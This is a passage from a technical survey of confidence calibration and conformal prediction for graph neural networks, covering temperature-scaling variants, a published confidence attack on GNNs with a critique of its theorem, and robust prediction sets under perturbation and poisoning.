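The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits of a trained model by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i=\text{softmax}(z_i/T).$$

A node with logits (2, 1, 0) has a confidence of 67%. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ of 0.5 gives (4, 2, 0) and raises the confidence to 87%, while a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted label never changes. Users choose the $T$ that minimises the NLL on labelled validation nodes. They do not minimise the ECE directly because it jumps whenever a node moves between bins. In Bahi's analysis, the best temperature is $1/\kappa$, which is 0.34 for the familiar nodes in the example and 6.3 for the noisy ones.

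A single temperature often removes most of the calibration error. In tests by Teixeira and colleagues, it reduced the GCN's ECE from 0.041 to 0.011 on PubMed and from 0.235 to 0.052 on CiteSeer.

However, it gives nodes with the same logits the same confidence, whatever their neighbours. Suppose 200 validation nodes all have logits (1, 0), which gives a confidence of 73%. The model correctly labels 90% of the 100 nodes that resemble their neighbours and 60% of the other 100, whose neighbours come from several classes. Minimising NLL gives $T=0.91$, which raises every node's confidence to 75%. This equals the overall accuracy, so the ECE is zero, but the confidence is 15 points too low for the first group and 15 points too high for the second. Correcting both requires a temperature of 0.46 for the first group and 2.5 for the second.

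### A temperature for each node

CaGCN, the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, uses a second GCN to choose the temperatures. This GCN takes the trained model's logits, passes them along the links and outputs one number per node, which the function $\ln(1+e^x)$ makes positive. As a node's temperature goes from zero to infinity, its confidence falls from 100% to $1/C$, so CaGCN can reach any confidence in that range without changing the predicted label.

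CaGCN assumes that linked nodes should have similar confidence. To check this, Wang, Liu and colleagues added up the differences in confidence across all the links in Cora. The sum fell from 240 to 172 after ordinary temperature scaling, and to 165 with CaGCN. This is weak support, because raising every confidence towards 100% also shrinks the differences.

Hsu and colleagues looked for properties that predict how badly calibrated a node is. Training nodes and their direct neighbours were better calibrated than more distant nodes, and nodes whose neighbours had the same predicted label were better calibrated than nodes whose neighbours disagreed. Calibration was worse at nodes with lower confidence than their neighbours. Their method, graph attention temperature scaling (GATS), builds these findings into a formula:

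$$T_i=T_0+\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{softplus}\Bigl(\omega\,\delta_i+\sum_{j\in N_i\cup\{i\}}\alpha_{ij}\,\gamma_j\,\tau_j^{h}\Bigr).$$

As in CaGCN, softplus is $\ln(1+e^x)$. The learned constant $T_0$ corrects for the general underconfidence. The term $\delta_i$ is the node's confidence minus the average confidence of its neighbours, so a node at 60% with neighbours at 80% and 90% has $\delta_i=-0.25$. Each $\tau_j^h$ is a number computed from the logits of node $j$, which are sorted by size so that the result does not depend on which class each logit belongs to. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are larger for neighbours with similar logits, and $\gamma_j$ adjusts the contribution of training nodes and their neighbours. The formula averages $H=8$ versions of the calculation. On Cora, which has seven classes, GATS has only 60 learned parameters.

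The table gives the ECE of a GCN, averaged over 75 runs with 15% of the nodes labelled.

| Graph | Uncorrected | One temperature | CaGCN | GATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.130 | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.036 |
| CiteSeer | 0.107 | 0.052 | 0.069 | 0.044 |
| PubMed | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| CoraFull | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.038 |
| Amazon Computers | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Coauthor CS | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.009 |

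On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, a single temperature gives most of the improvement in calibration, and GATS improves on it by less than the variation between runs. GATS helps most clearly on CoraFull, the version of Cora with 70 classes. CaGCN is less stable, and on Coauthor CS it left the GCN worse calibrated than it was without CaGCN. On CoraFull, CaGCN needed more than 5% of all nodes as calibration data to give acceptable results, while GATS needed few nodes.

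Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied how calibration error varies with a node's number of links, which GATS does not use. After correcting a GNN with CaGCN, they found the largest errors at the most connected nodes on sparse graphs such as PubMed, and at the least connected nodes on denser graphs such as Amazon Photos and ogbn-arxiv. Their method, *GETS*, trains several small GNNs that each set temperatures from different inputs, such as the logits, the features or the number of links. Another network sets the weight of each GNN at each node. If two of the GNNs give temperatures of 0.5 and 2 for a node with logits (2, 0), and their weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the combined logits are $0.7\times(4,0)+0.3\times(1,0)=(3.1,0)$. The confidence is then 96%, and the label again stays the same. Zhuang and colleagues report an ECE at least 25% lower than that of earlier methods across ten datasets.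 They used bins with equal numbers of nodes, while Hsu and colleagues used bins of equal width, so the two studies' ECE values are not directly comparable.

Bahi's artificial graph suggests why both the number of links and the mix of classes around a node should affect its temperature. The correct weight for a node with $d$ neighbours, a share $h$ of them in its own class, is

$$\frac{2(2h-1)\,r\,d}{\sigma^2+4r^2h(1-h)}.$$

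This is 11.8 for ten neighbours and 5.9 for five neighbours at $h=0.9$, and 4.3 for ten neighbours at $h=0.7$. If all nodes share one classifier weight, the node with five neighbours needs twice the temperature of the node with ten at $h=0.9$, and the node at $h=0.7$ needs 2.7 times as much. *HoTS* (2026) uses the same family of random graphs to derive a rule that links temperature to local homophily. According to *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation* (2026), HoTS lowers the temperature of nodes that appear to have many neighbours of their own class.

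Bahi proves that a single temperature is the best possible correction, but only if the slope is the same at every node. When the network averages over neighbours, the slope grows with a node's number of links, so the condition fails on any graph where that number varies.

### Changing the edge weights

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's outputs without changing message passing. *Calibrating Graph Neural Networks from a Data-centric Perspective* (2024) instead proposes changing the input graph with a method called DCGC, which gives some links more weight in the adjacency matrix. One module uses the gradient of the prediction loss to learn larger weights for the links that matter most to the predictions. Another gives more weight to links between nodes with similar predicted class probabilities.

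Suppose a node averages the scores of four neighbours, of which three have (3, 0) and one has (0, 3). The average is (2.25, 0.75) and the confidence is 82%. If the links to the three agreeing neighbours count double, the scores become (2.57, 0.43) and the confidence rises to about 90%. This helps an underconfident model when most neighbours are right, but it raises confidence in the wrong label when most are wrong. Unlike temperature scaling, reweighting can also change the predicted label. In tests on eight datasets, DCGC lowered the ECE by 36.4% on average compared with earlier methods, and accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. Users can also apply temperature scaling after DCGC.

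### Temperatures chosen before a shift

All these methods need labelled nodes that resemble the nodes the model will be used on. If a model is calibrated on Bahi's artificial graph at a homophily of 0.9 and then applied to a graph with 0.7, the slope falls to 0.37, and predictions with 90% confidence are right only 69% of the time. More validation labels from the original graph do not help. A shift towards more homophily makes the model underconfident, while added feature noise can only make it overconfident.

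Bahi's method, STAC, tries to set the temperature without labels from the new graph. It makes two estimates of the model's accuracy on that graph, one from the share of nodes whose confidence exceeds a threshold chosen earlier, and one from how often predictions agree when the method slightly perturbs the features and links. It then picks the temperature that makes the average confidence equal the lower estimate.

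The table shows the ECE on five real graphs after noise is added to their features. The last column uses the best single temperature for the noisy graph, and finding it requires that graph's labels.

| Graph (homophily) | Uncorrected | STAC | Temperature from before the shift | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (0.84) | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Minesweeper (0.68) | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
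| Tolokers (0.59) | 0.132 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Amazon Ratings (0.38) | 0.085 | 0.432 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| Roman Empire (0.05) | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.022 |

STAC left all five graphs worse calibrated than no correction. On Amazon Ratings, it estimated the accuracy at 81% when the true accuracy was 38%, and the resulting ECE almost exactly matched this 43-point gap. The temperature from before the shift lowered the ECE on four of the five graphs and raised it only on Roman Empire, which is better than Bahi's general argument suggests. When the labels were known, a single temperature brought the ECE to 0.024 or less on all five. The missing information is therefore the model's accuracy on the new graph, which is hard to estimate without labels.

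### Groups that a good average hides

A graph can have a low overall ECE even when groups of its nodes are badly calibrated, as in the example where 200 nodes had an ECE of zero although confidence was off by 15 points in each half.

This happens on real graphs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning*, measured ECE separately for the 25% of nodes with the most links. The table shows their results for a GCN on PubMed. SimCalib sets temperatures partly from the similarity between nodes, and AdvCali is their own method.

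| Method | ECE, whole graph | ECE, most connected quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| CaGCN | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| SimCalib | 0.011 | 0.036 |
| DCGC | 0.012 | 0.038 |
| GATS | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| AdvCali | 0.011 | 0.026 |

GATS cut the overall ECE to a quarter of its original value but nearly tripled it for the most connected nodes. The GCN was underconfident on the graph as a whole but overconfident on many of the highly connected nodes, especially where its confidence was already high. The correction methods raised confidence for the highly connected nodes too. In fraud detection, accounts with many transactions may matter most, and an operator who checks only the overall ECE would conclude that the correction had worked.

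Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training loss is the cause, because the NLL rewards higher scores for the correct class instead of agreement between confidence and accuracy. This explanation is incomplete, because the NLL also penalises overconfidence. More likely, the temperature models learn the general tendency of the graph and miss the smaller group that needs the opposite correction.

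AdvCali looks for such groups during training. One network assigns nodes to groups to maximize the gap between confidence and accuracy within them, while the calibration model, which sets the temperatures, learns to close the gap. AdvCali had the lowest overall ECE on all eight graphs in the study, in some cases by a tiny margin. For the most connected nodes, it was still worse than no correction on PubMed, Amazon Photos and Amazon Computers. The comparison did not include GETS, which can take the number of links as an input.

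Calibration can also be poor within a group of predictions defined by their confidence, even when the overall ECE is low. On Friendster, a social network with four classes where the best model was right 35% of the time, Teixeira and colleagues found that a GCN had an ECE of 0.04 after temperature scaling. Most of its predictions were close to guesses, which keeps the ECE low. Among predictions with more than 50% confidence, the ones a user would act on, the ECE was 0.17.

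### An attack that keeps the label

An attacker can exploit the same gap between overall figures and individual nodes. A developer who sees accuracy fall will look for a cause, but an attack that changes only confidence leaves accuracy unchanged. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed such an attack on GNNs in *The Confidence Trap*. An underconfidence attack lowers the confidence in a node's predicted label, and an overconfidence attack raises it. For example, a fraudster whom the model flags with 99% confidence might add links to both honest and fraudulent accounts until the model's confidence drops to 60%, too low for automatic action.

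The white-box attack takes place after the model is trained and calibrated, and it uses the model's gradients and confidence scores. The attacker may add or remove at most five links, all attached to the target node. The attacked model is a GCN trained on 60% of the nodes, and the calibration methods are fitted on a separate 12.5%.

The basic version of the attack adapts a method from image classification. It repeatedly changes the link with the strongest gradient to shrink the gap between the two most likely classes. The gap is already smallest when two classes have 50% each, but with $C > 2$ classes, confidence can fall further, to as low as $1/C$. Shrinking the gap also raises the probability of the runner-up, which can overtake the original label and end the attack. The attack often failed this way on nodes with around 55% confidence.

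The full version, UGCA, minimises the distance between the predicted probabilities and an even split:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{C}p_k\ln(C\,p_k).$$

Its gradient weights the change in each class's probability by $\ln(Cp_k)$, apart from a constant that cancels because the probabilities sum to one. For probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the weights are 0.41, 0.18 and −1.20. The attack therefore lowers the probabilities of the two leading classes and raises the third, whereas the basic attack lowers the first and raises the second.

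UGCA adds three more components. First, it estimates what the gap between the top two classes would be after each possible change and multiplies the gradient by this estimate. If the gap is 0.10, a change that would shrink it by 0.04 keeps a positive score, while one that would shrink it by 0.15 gets a negative score because it would probably flip the label. Second, if the label flips anyway, the attack switches to a loss that restores it. Third, it keeps several altered graphs at each step and continues from the best of them, so one bad choice does not end the search.

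On 100 target nodes, UGCA succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 36 points on average. The basic attack succeeded on 76 nodes and lowered confidence by 29 points on average. Changing the target's links at random also succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 24 points, about two thirds of UGCA's reduction. An attacker can therefore do much of the damage without knowing anything about the model.

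### Nine calibration methods under attack

Dang and colleagues attacked GCNs after correcting them with nine methods. The methods not yet described are vector scaling, which rescales each class's logit separately; matrix scaling, which also mixes the classes' logits; and ensemble temperature scaling, which blends the scaled probabilities with the original ones and a uniform distribution. Each cell gives the ECE under the basic underconfidence attack and then under the full one.

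| Method | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Coauthor Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 0.048 → 0.089 | 0.065 → 0.100 | 0.074 → 0.135 | 0.068 → 0.113 |
| Vector scaling | 0.051 → 0.091 | 0.053 → 0.082 | 0.081 → 0.145 | 0.069 → 0.103 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.044 → 0.073 | 0.057 → 0.086 | 0.076 → 0.135 | 0.036 → 0.081 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.047 → 0.096 | 0.047 → 0.079 | 0.052 → 0.162 | 0.076 → 0.118 |
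| CaGCN | 0.052 → 0.108 | 0.041 → 0.113 | 0.052 → 0.152 | 0.067 → 0.131 |
| GATS | 0.054 → 0.125 | 0.056 → 0.116 | 0.065 → 0.151 | 0.084 → 0.120 |
| SimCalib | 0.055 → 0.124 | 0.047 → 0.113 | 0.052 → 0.152 | 0.075 → 0.120 |
| GETS | 0.034 → 0.066 | 0.043 → 0.071 | 0.054 → 0.120 | 0.049 → 0.078 |
| DCGC | 0.028 → 0.028 | 0.060 → 0.058 | 0.062 → 0.065 | 0.005 → 0.011 |

DCGC had the lowest ECE under the full attack on all eight graphs in the study, and its ECE was hardly higher than under the basic attack. Dang and colleagues conclude that using the graph is the key to robustness, but their results support this for DCGC and not in general. CaGCN, GATS and SimCalib also use the graph, and all three did worse than a single temperature under the full attack on these four graphs. When a method sets a node's temperature from its neighbours, false links can distort the temperature as well as the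 logits. DCGC may do better because it gives less weight to links between nodes with different predictions. An attack designed around DCGC's edge weights would be a stricter test, since many defences that withstood standard attacks on labels failed against attacks built for them.

The figures before the arrows do not come from an unattacked model. Dang and colleagues report the ECE without an attack for five of the methods on four graphs. On Cora, it was 0.019 for CaGCN, which the full attack more than quintupled, and 0.045 for a single temperature, which the full attack doubled. DCGC's ECE fell from 0.047 to 0.028 under attack, which can happen if the model was overconfident before. On PubMed, however, CaGCN's ECE without an attack was 0.130, more than twice its value under the basic attack. The two sets of results probably come from different training runs. The full attack raised CaGCN's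 ECE on PubMed by 0.02 or by at least 0.10, depending on which baseline is right.

The ECE values are also low compared with the 36-point fall in confidence on the 100 targets. If a well-calibrated model's confidence fell by that much at every test node, its ECE would be about 0.36, but the highest value in the table is 0.162, so the average fall over the test nodes must have been much smaller.

When Dang and colleagues raised the budget from half to twice the average number of links on Cora and CoraML, the ECE of temperature scaling, vector scaling and matrix scaling kept rising, while DCGC's levelled off. With more calibration data, DCGC improved steadily, while CaGCN, which did well with little data, became worse.

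The overconfidence attack had weaker effects. Dang and colleagues tested it on four graphs and five methods, and the ECE rose in only 13 of the 20 cases, by at most 0.034. The ECE stayed the same or fell in the other seven, although they call the attack consistently effective.

### Whether accurate models are more exposed

Dang and colleagues also present a theorem about ideal attacks with unlimited power over confidence. For a model with accuracy $a$ on $K$ classes, it states that

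$$\text{ECE}_{\text{under}}=a-\frac1K,\qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{over}}=\frac{(K-2)\,a+1}{K}.$$

Both expressions grow with $a$, and they conclude that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both attacks.

If every confidence equals $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, all nodes fall into one bin and the standard ECE is $a-1/K$, where $a$ is the accuracy. On PubMed, which has three classes, a GCN reached 87.7% accuracy in the tests by Teixeira and colleagues, so the ECE at this limit of underconfidence is 0.54.

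The overconfidence formula is wrong. If every confidence is 100%, all nodes again share one bin, and the gap is $1-a$. A model that is always right and always 100% confident is therefore perfectly calibrated, but the formula gives it an ECE of $(K-1)/K$, or 0.86 with seven classes. On PubMed, the true limit is 0.12, while the formula gives 0.63.

The proof in the appendix uses a different measure, the class-wise ECE. For each class $k$, this measure compares the probability that the model gives to class $k$ with the share of nodes that truly belong to it, and then averages over the classes. An ideal overconfidence attack gives every node a probability of 1 for its predicted class and 0 for the others. Among the nodes with probability 0 for class $k$, the proof should count those that truly belong to class $k$, which are errors. It instead counts the correct predictions of the other classes,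 so its result grows with accuracy.

After this correction, each misclassified node counts twice, once in the class that the model wrongly predicted and once in its true class. With 100 nodes, three classes and 10 errors, the class-wise ECE is $20/(100\times3)=0.067$, whereas the published formula gives 0.63. In general it is

$$\frac{2(1-a)}{K},$$

which falls as accuracy rises. The underconfidence result does not hold for the class-wise measure either. If every class has a probability of $1/K$ and the classes are equally common, the class-wise ECE is zero.

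The claim about accurate models is therefore half right. Under the standard ECE, higher accuracy gives an underconfidence attack more room and an overconfidence attack less. With seven classes and 81% accuracy, the limits are 0.67 for underconfidence and 0.19 for overconfidence. The lower limit fits the overconfidence attack's weak results, because an accurate, calibrated model is already confident about most nodes. The overconfidence attack can still matter more to a user, because higher confidence in wrong labels lets errors through, while lower confidence in correct labels adds time for human checks.

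Dang and colleagues also infer from the theorem that tasks with more classes are more vulnerable. For the standard ECE, this holds for the ideal underconfidence attack, but the limit under overconfidence does not depend on the number of classes. When the attack changes only five links, even the underconfidence results do not follow the predicted order. The full attack raised the ECE of the nine methods to between 0.011 and 0.027 on ogbn-arxiv, which has 40 classes, and to between 0.065 and 0.162 on PubMed, which has three.

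## Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence but does not guarantee that the confidence is accurate, even on an unchanged graph. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee by returning a set of classes for each node instead of a single label. The user chooses a target, such as 90%, and the set contains the true class with at least that probability, however good or bad the model is. Coverage is the share of nodes whose sets contain their true class. The guarantee depends on calibration nodes and test nodes being interchangeable, so a shift or an attack can break it.

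### Split conformal prediction step by step

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and some labelled nodes that had no part in training, the calibration nodes. A nonconformity score $s(i,y)$ measures how badly class $y$ fits node $i$. A simple choice is one minus the model's probability for $y$. For $n$ calibration nodes and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the steps are:

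1. Compute the score of the true class at each calibration node.
2. Sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $q$, where $k=(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.
3. For a new node, return every class whose score is at most $q$.

With 99 calibration nodes and a 90% target, $k=0.9\times100=90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 30%. A paper with probabilities of 55% for neural networks, 35% for reinforcement learning and 10% for theory gets a set of two classes, and a paper with 80%, 17% and 3% gets a set of one. If there are seven classes and none reaches 30%, the set is empty.

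The guarantee follows from where the test node's score for its true class ranks among the 99 calibration scores. If every order of these 100 scores is equally likely, the test score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. It is at most the 90th smallest calibration score when it is in one of the first 90 positions, which has a probability of 90%.

This argument does not depend on the model's accuracy, so a poor model also reaches 90% coverage, but with larger sets. With random scores, the sets would contain about 90% of the classes on average, or 6.3 out of seven. The usual measure of quality is therefore the average set size at a given coverage.

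The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. Under the formula in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024), the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration nodes and about 1 point with 1,000. Zargarbashi et al. consider 1,000 labelled nodes unrealistic for many graphs, where extra labels could also be used for training.

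### Why a random split of a graph is enough

Exchangeability is the assumption that reordering the data does not change its joint distribution. It is weaker than independence, so it can hold even though the nodes of a graph depend on one another.

In the transductive setting, a random split makes the calibration and test nodes exchangeable. Once training ends, every node whose label was not used in training has a fixed score for its true class. If the user then draws the calibration nodes at random from these nodes, any of them could equally well have been a test node. Akansha (2024), in *RoCP-GNN*, traces this argument to earlier work by Huang and colleagues and explains that it holds because a GNN's output does not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed, so the model cannot treat calibration and test nodes differently.

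The argument fails if the model trains on the calibration labels, because the calibration scores would then be unusually low. It also fails if the calibration nodes come from one part of the graph and the test nodes from another.

### Coverage for groups of nodes

Average coverage can hide groups with poor coverage, just as a low ECE can hide badly calibrated groups. If 80% of the nodes are easy and have 95% coverage, and the other 20% are hard and have 70%, the average is 90%. Prediction sets built with a score of one minus the class probability tend to cover easy nodes too often and hard nodes too rarely.

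Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use a different score, which adds a random fraction $u$ of the probability of $y$ to the total probability of all classes more likely than $y$. For the paper with class probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10%, and $u=0.5$, the scores are 0.275, 0.725 and 0.95. Sets based on this score tend to be larger where the model is unsure, which reduces the difference in coverage between easy and hard nodes but does not remove it.

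Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reweighted Conformal Prediction for Graph Neural Networks*, divide the graph into communities of closely linked nodes and calibrate each one separately. They also train a second GNN to predict the size of the first one's errors and use its output to rescale the scores. On 15 graphs, they report smaller sets and intervals than earlier conformal methods, with no loss of coverage.

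Setting a separate threshold for each group requires many labels. With a 90% target, each group needs at least nine calibration nodes. With only eight, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set includes every class. If 99 calibration nodes are split into nine groups of 11, each threshold is the largest score in its group, so a single unusual node can determine it.

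### Scores smoothed over neighbours

Diffusion adaptive prediction sets (DAPS) use links to make the sets smaller. *HeAD-CP* (2026) gives the formula, in which each class score of node $v$ moves towards the average score of the same class at its neighbours:

$$s'(v,y)=(1-\lambda)\,s(v,y)+\lambda\,\bar s_{N}(v,y).$$

The formula uses only the neighbours' scores for class $y$, so it does not need their labels. Suppose a node has scores of 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90 for three classes, its neighbours average 0.15, 0.90 and 0.95, and $\lambda=0.5$. The smoothed scores are 0.30, 0.78 and 0.93. At a threshold of 0.70, smoothing shrinks the set from two classes to one. DAPS also recomputes the threshold from the smoothed scores of the calibration nodes.

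Smoothing preserves the coverage guarantee as long as it treats calibration and test nodes alike, but it can make prediction sets larger or smaller. If the node's true class is the first one but most of its neighbours belong to the second, the neighbours' average scores for the three classes might be 0.85, 0.25 and 0.90. Smoothing then raises the true class's score from 0.45 to 0.65. If this happens at many calibration nodes, the threshold rises and sets grow across the whole graph.

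Two methods from 2026 adapt the smoothing to heterophily. One, *HeAD-CP*, estimates each node's local homophily from the model's predicted labels and smooths less where homophily is low. This estimate led to too little smoothing on strongly homophilic graphs, so one version keeps a fixed amount of smoothing and adds a correction that is weaker where the model is unsure.

*Valid for Free* (2026) makes one decision for the whole graph. It takes the links between nodes whose labels the model already has and computes

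$$a=1-\frac{1-h}{1-P},$$

where $h$ is the edge homophily of these links and $P$ is the value expected by chance, found by squaring each class's share of the link ends and adding the squares. If 95% of link ends are in one class and 5% in another, $P$ is 0.905. An edge homophily of 0.90 then gives $a=-0.05$, and the method turns smoothing off, although nine in ten links join nodes of the same class. The calibration labels play no part in the decision.

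### Training for smaller sets

Ordinary training optimizes for accurate probabilities and ignores the size of the prediction sets. *TorchCP* (2024) describes CF-GNN, which adds a second GNN to correct the outputs of the first and trains it with a loss that approximates set size. The benchmark study *Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this training is possible because every step of conformal prediction has a smooth approximation.

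For example, a class with probability $p_y$ is in the set if $p_y$ is at least a cutoff $c$. A smooth version gives it a membership of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(p_y-c)/T}},$$

which is close to 1 well above the cutoff and close to 0 well below it. With $c=0.30$ and $T=0.1$, the paper with probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10% has memberships of 0.92, 0.62 and 0.12. Their sum is 1.67, compared with a true set size of 2, and training can lower this sum by gradient descent. The user then discards the training cutoff and computes the final threshold from labelled nodes that the correction model has not seen. This last step preserves the guarantee.

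Akansha's RoCP-GNN trains the GNN itself with the same kind of loss, so it needs no second network. The method does not address attacks, although "RoCP" stands for "robust conformal prediction". In experiments on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed with random splits of calibration and test nodes, Akansha reports smaller sets at unchanged accuracy.

The printed loss also probably contains an error. Akansha subtracts 1 from each class membership so that sets with one class are not penalized. Subtracting a constant does not change the gradient, so training still pushes these sets to shrink. The formula would need to subtract 1 from the set size and replace negative results with zero.

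### Growing graphs

In the inductive setting, a new node changes the scores of nearby nodes through message passing, so calibration scores computed before it arrived are out of date.

In Bahi's artificial graph, suppose 90% of each node's neighbours share its class and $r=\sigma=1$. The prediction set includes a class if the average of the neighbours' features lies far enough on that class's side. A threshold calibrated when every node has five neighbours gives 90% coverage. If the graph grows until every node has ten, the averages become less noisy, and the same threshold gives about 96% coverage.

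When the graph grows, the remedy is to recompute the calibration nodes' scores on the current graph and take a new threshold from them. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, cite their earlier proof that this preserves the coverage guarantee. It requires no new labels, but the new nodes must still be exchangeable with the calibration nodes, as if the graph grew by revealing a random part of a larger graph.

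### Natural shift

Recomputing scores does not restore the coverage guarantee if the new nodes are of a different kind from the calibration nodes. If the calibration nodes in Bahi's graph all have ten neighbours and the test nodes have only five, coverage at the test nodes is about 82% instead of 90%, even with all scores up to date. Splits by date, popularity or position in the graph break exchangeability in this way. Coverage rises if the model fits the test nodes better than the calibration nodes, and falls if it fits them worse.

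The sets can contain only known classes, so nodes of an unknown class have zero coverage at any threshold. If 10% of the test nodes belong to such a class and the rest keep 90% coverage, overall coverage is 81%. Pure concept shift can also lower coverage, and no method can detect it without new labels.

Neighbourhood adaptive prediction sets (NAPS) are a correction for graphs whose nodes are not exchangeable. NAPS gives each calibration node $i$ a weight $w_i$ based on its position relative to the test node and computes a separate threshold for each test node:

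$$q_v=Q_{1-\alpha}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\,\delta_{s_i}+w_v\,\delta_{\infty}\Bigr).$$

The weights sum to one, so the expression in brackets is a distribution that puts weight $w_i$ on the score $s_i$ and weight $w_v$ on infinity. $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is its $(1-\alpha)$ quantile. Suppose the test node and 20 calibration nodes near it have equal weights, and all other nodes have zero weight. The threshold for a 90% target is then the 19th smallest of the 20 scores. With eight or fewer calibration nodes nearby, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every class.

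NAPS is the only method in the benchmark study that can work without exchangeability, but its guarantee is looser than the standard one. Its coverage can fall further below the target level the more the test node differs from the calibration nodes with high weights. NAPS therefore suits a graph whose regions differ from one another but each contain labelled nodes. It cannot help under the locality split of Bazhenov and colleagues, where the test nodes are far from all the labelled ones.

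Zargarbashi and colleagues describe another correction, by Cauchois and colleagues, which enlarges the sets enough to maintain coverage under any test distribution within a given distance of the calibration distribution. The user has to supply or estimate this distance, which is difficult without labels from after the shift.

Recent work has concentrated on set size and attacks. *HeAD-CP*, *Valid for Free* and the method of Zhang and colleagues all aim for smaller sets under the usual assumption, and two further studies from 2025 evaluate prediction sets under perturbation. GraphLand's temporal splits could be used to test coverage under natural shift. This would require only calibration labels from the earlier period and a count of the later nodes whose sets contain their true class.

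### How randomised smoothing bounds the change in a score

An attacker who alters a test node can push the score of its true class above the threshold. Robust conformal prediction aims for coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ even if the attacker makes the worst possible change within a budget. This requires an upper bound on how much such a change can raise the score.

Randomised smoothing provides one for any model. It replaces the score with its average over many noisy copies of the input, $\hat s(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[s(x+\epsilon,y)]$. Two inputs that are close together produce largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their averages cannot differ much. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score lies between 0 and 1, and the clean average is $p$, then moving the input by a distance of up to $r$ cannot raise the average above

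$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\Bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $r=0.125$, an average of 0.70 can rise to 0.85 at most.

The defender computes this upper limit for every calibration node and takes the threshold from the limits instead of the scores. In the example, the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.85. The paper with probabilities of 80%, 17% and 3%, taken here as averages over the noise, now gets a set of two classes, because its second score, 0.83, is below the new threshold. The higher threshold applies to every node, so sets can grow even without an attack.

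The same limits give a lower bound on coverage under attack when the user keeps the original threshold. A node with a clean score of up to 0.51 stays below 0.70 after any allowed change. If about 80% of calibration nodes have scores below 0.51, coverage under attack is at least about 80%.

The formula above uses only the average score over the noise, and very different scores can have the same average. If every noisy copy scores 0.5, a nearby input must also average 0.5, but the formula allows 0.69. CDF-aware sets (CAS), a method from Zargarbashi and colleagues, uses the whole distribution of scores, so it can give a tighter bound and smaller sets.

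CAS also handles poisoned calibration data. An attacker who changes the labels of a few calibration nodes can lower the threshold and make the sets too small. CAS finds the highest threshold that any clean version of the data could have produced, given a limit on the number of changed labels. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, changing two labels cut coverage from 89.7% to 85.9% without this correction. With the corrected threshold, coverage stayed at 90.1%, and the average set on clean data grew from 1.41 to 1.62 classes.

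### One certificate instead of many

Smoothing requires running the model on many noisy copies of each input, up to 10,000 in the CAS experiments. With fewer copies, the estimated average is less certain, so the defender must enlarge the sets further.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced this computation with BinCP, which turns each noisy copy into a yes-or-no answer. A class enters the set if its score is below a cutoff in at least a share $p$ of the copies, where the cutoff comes from the calibration nodes. To make the sets robust, BinCP lowers the required share from $p$ to the smallest share that an allowed attack could leave. This smallest share depends only on $p$, the noise and the attacker's budget, so BinCP computes one bound for the whole dataset, whereas CAS computes one for every calibration node. Exact confidence intervals for yes-or-no data are also narrower, and about 150 copies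 per image were enough on CIFAR-10.

The table gives average set sizes on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with $\sigma=0.25$ and 2,000 copies per image. The radius is the largest change to the image that the sets protect against.

| Radius | CAS, 90% target | BinCP, 90% target | CAS, 95% target | BinCP, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.12 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
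| 0.25 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.50 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 4.6 |

At radius 0.50 and a 95% target, the CAS sets contain almost every class. Robust sets also cover more than their target on clean data. For example, at radius 0.25, the BinCP sets for a 90% target covered 96.9% of the clean images. Smoothing helped even without the bounds. Under attack, an unsmoothed model's coverage fell to almost zero at small radii, while a smoothed model's coverage fell slowly.

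### Robust sets on graphs

These set sizes are all for images. Both studies also tested one graph, Cora-ML (also written CoraML), with a GCN and attacks on the words in papers. CAS gave smaller sets than an earlier smoothing method, but this comparison left out the allowance for a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only as the number of copies grows without limit. BinCP gave smaller sets than CAS with the allowance included.

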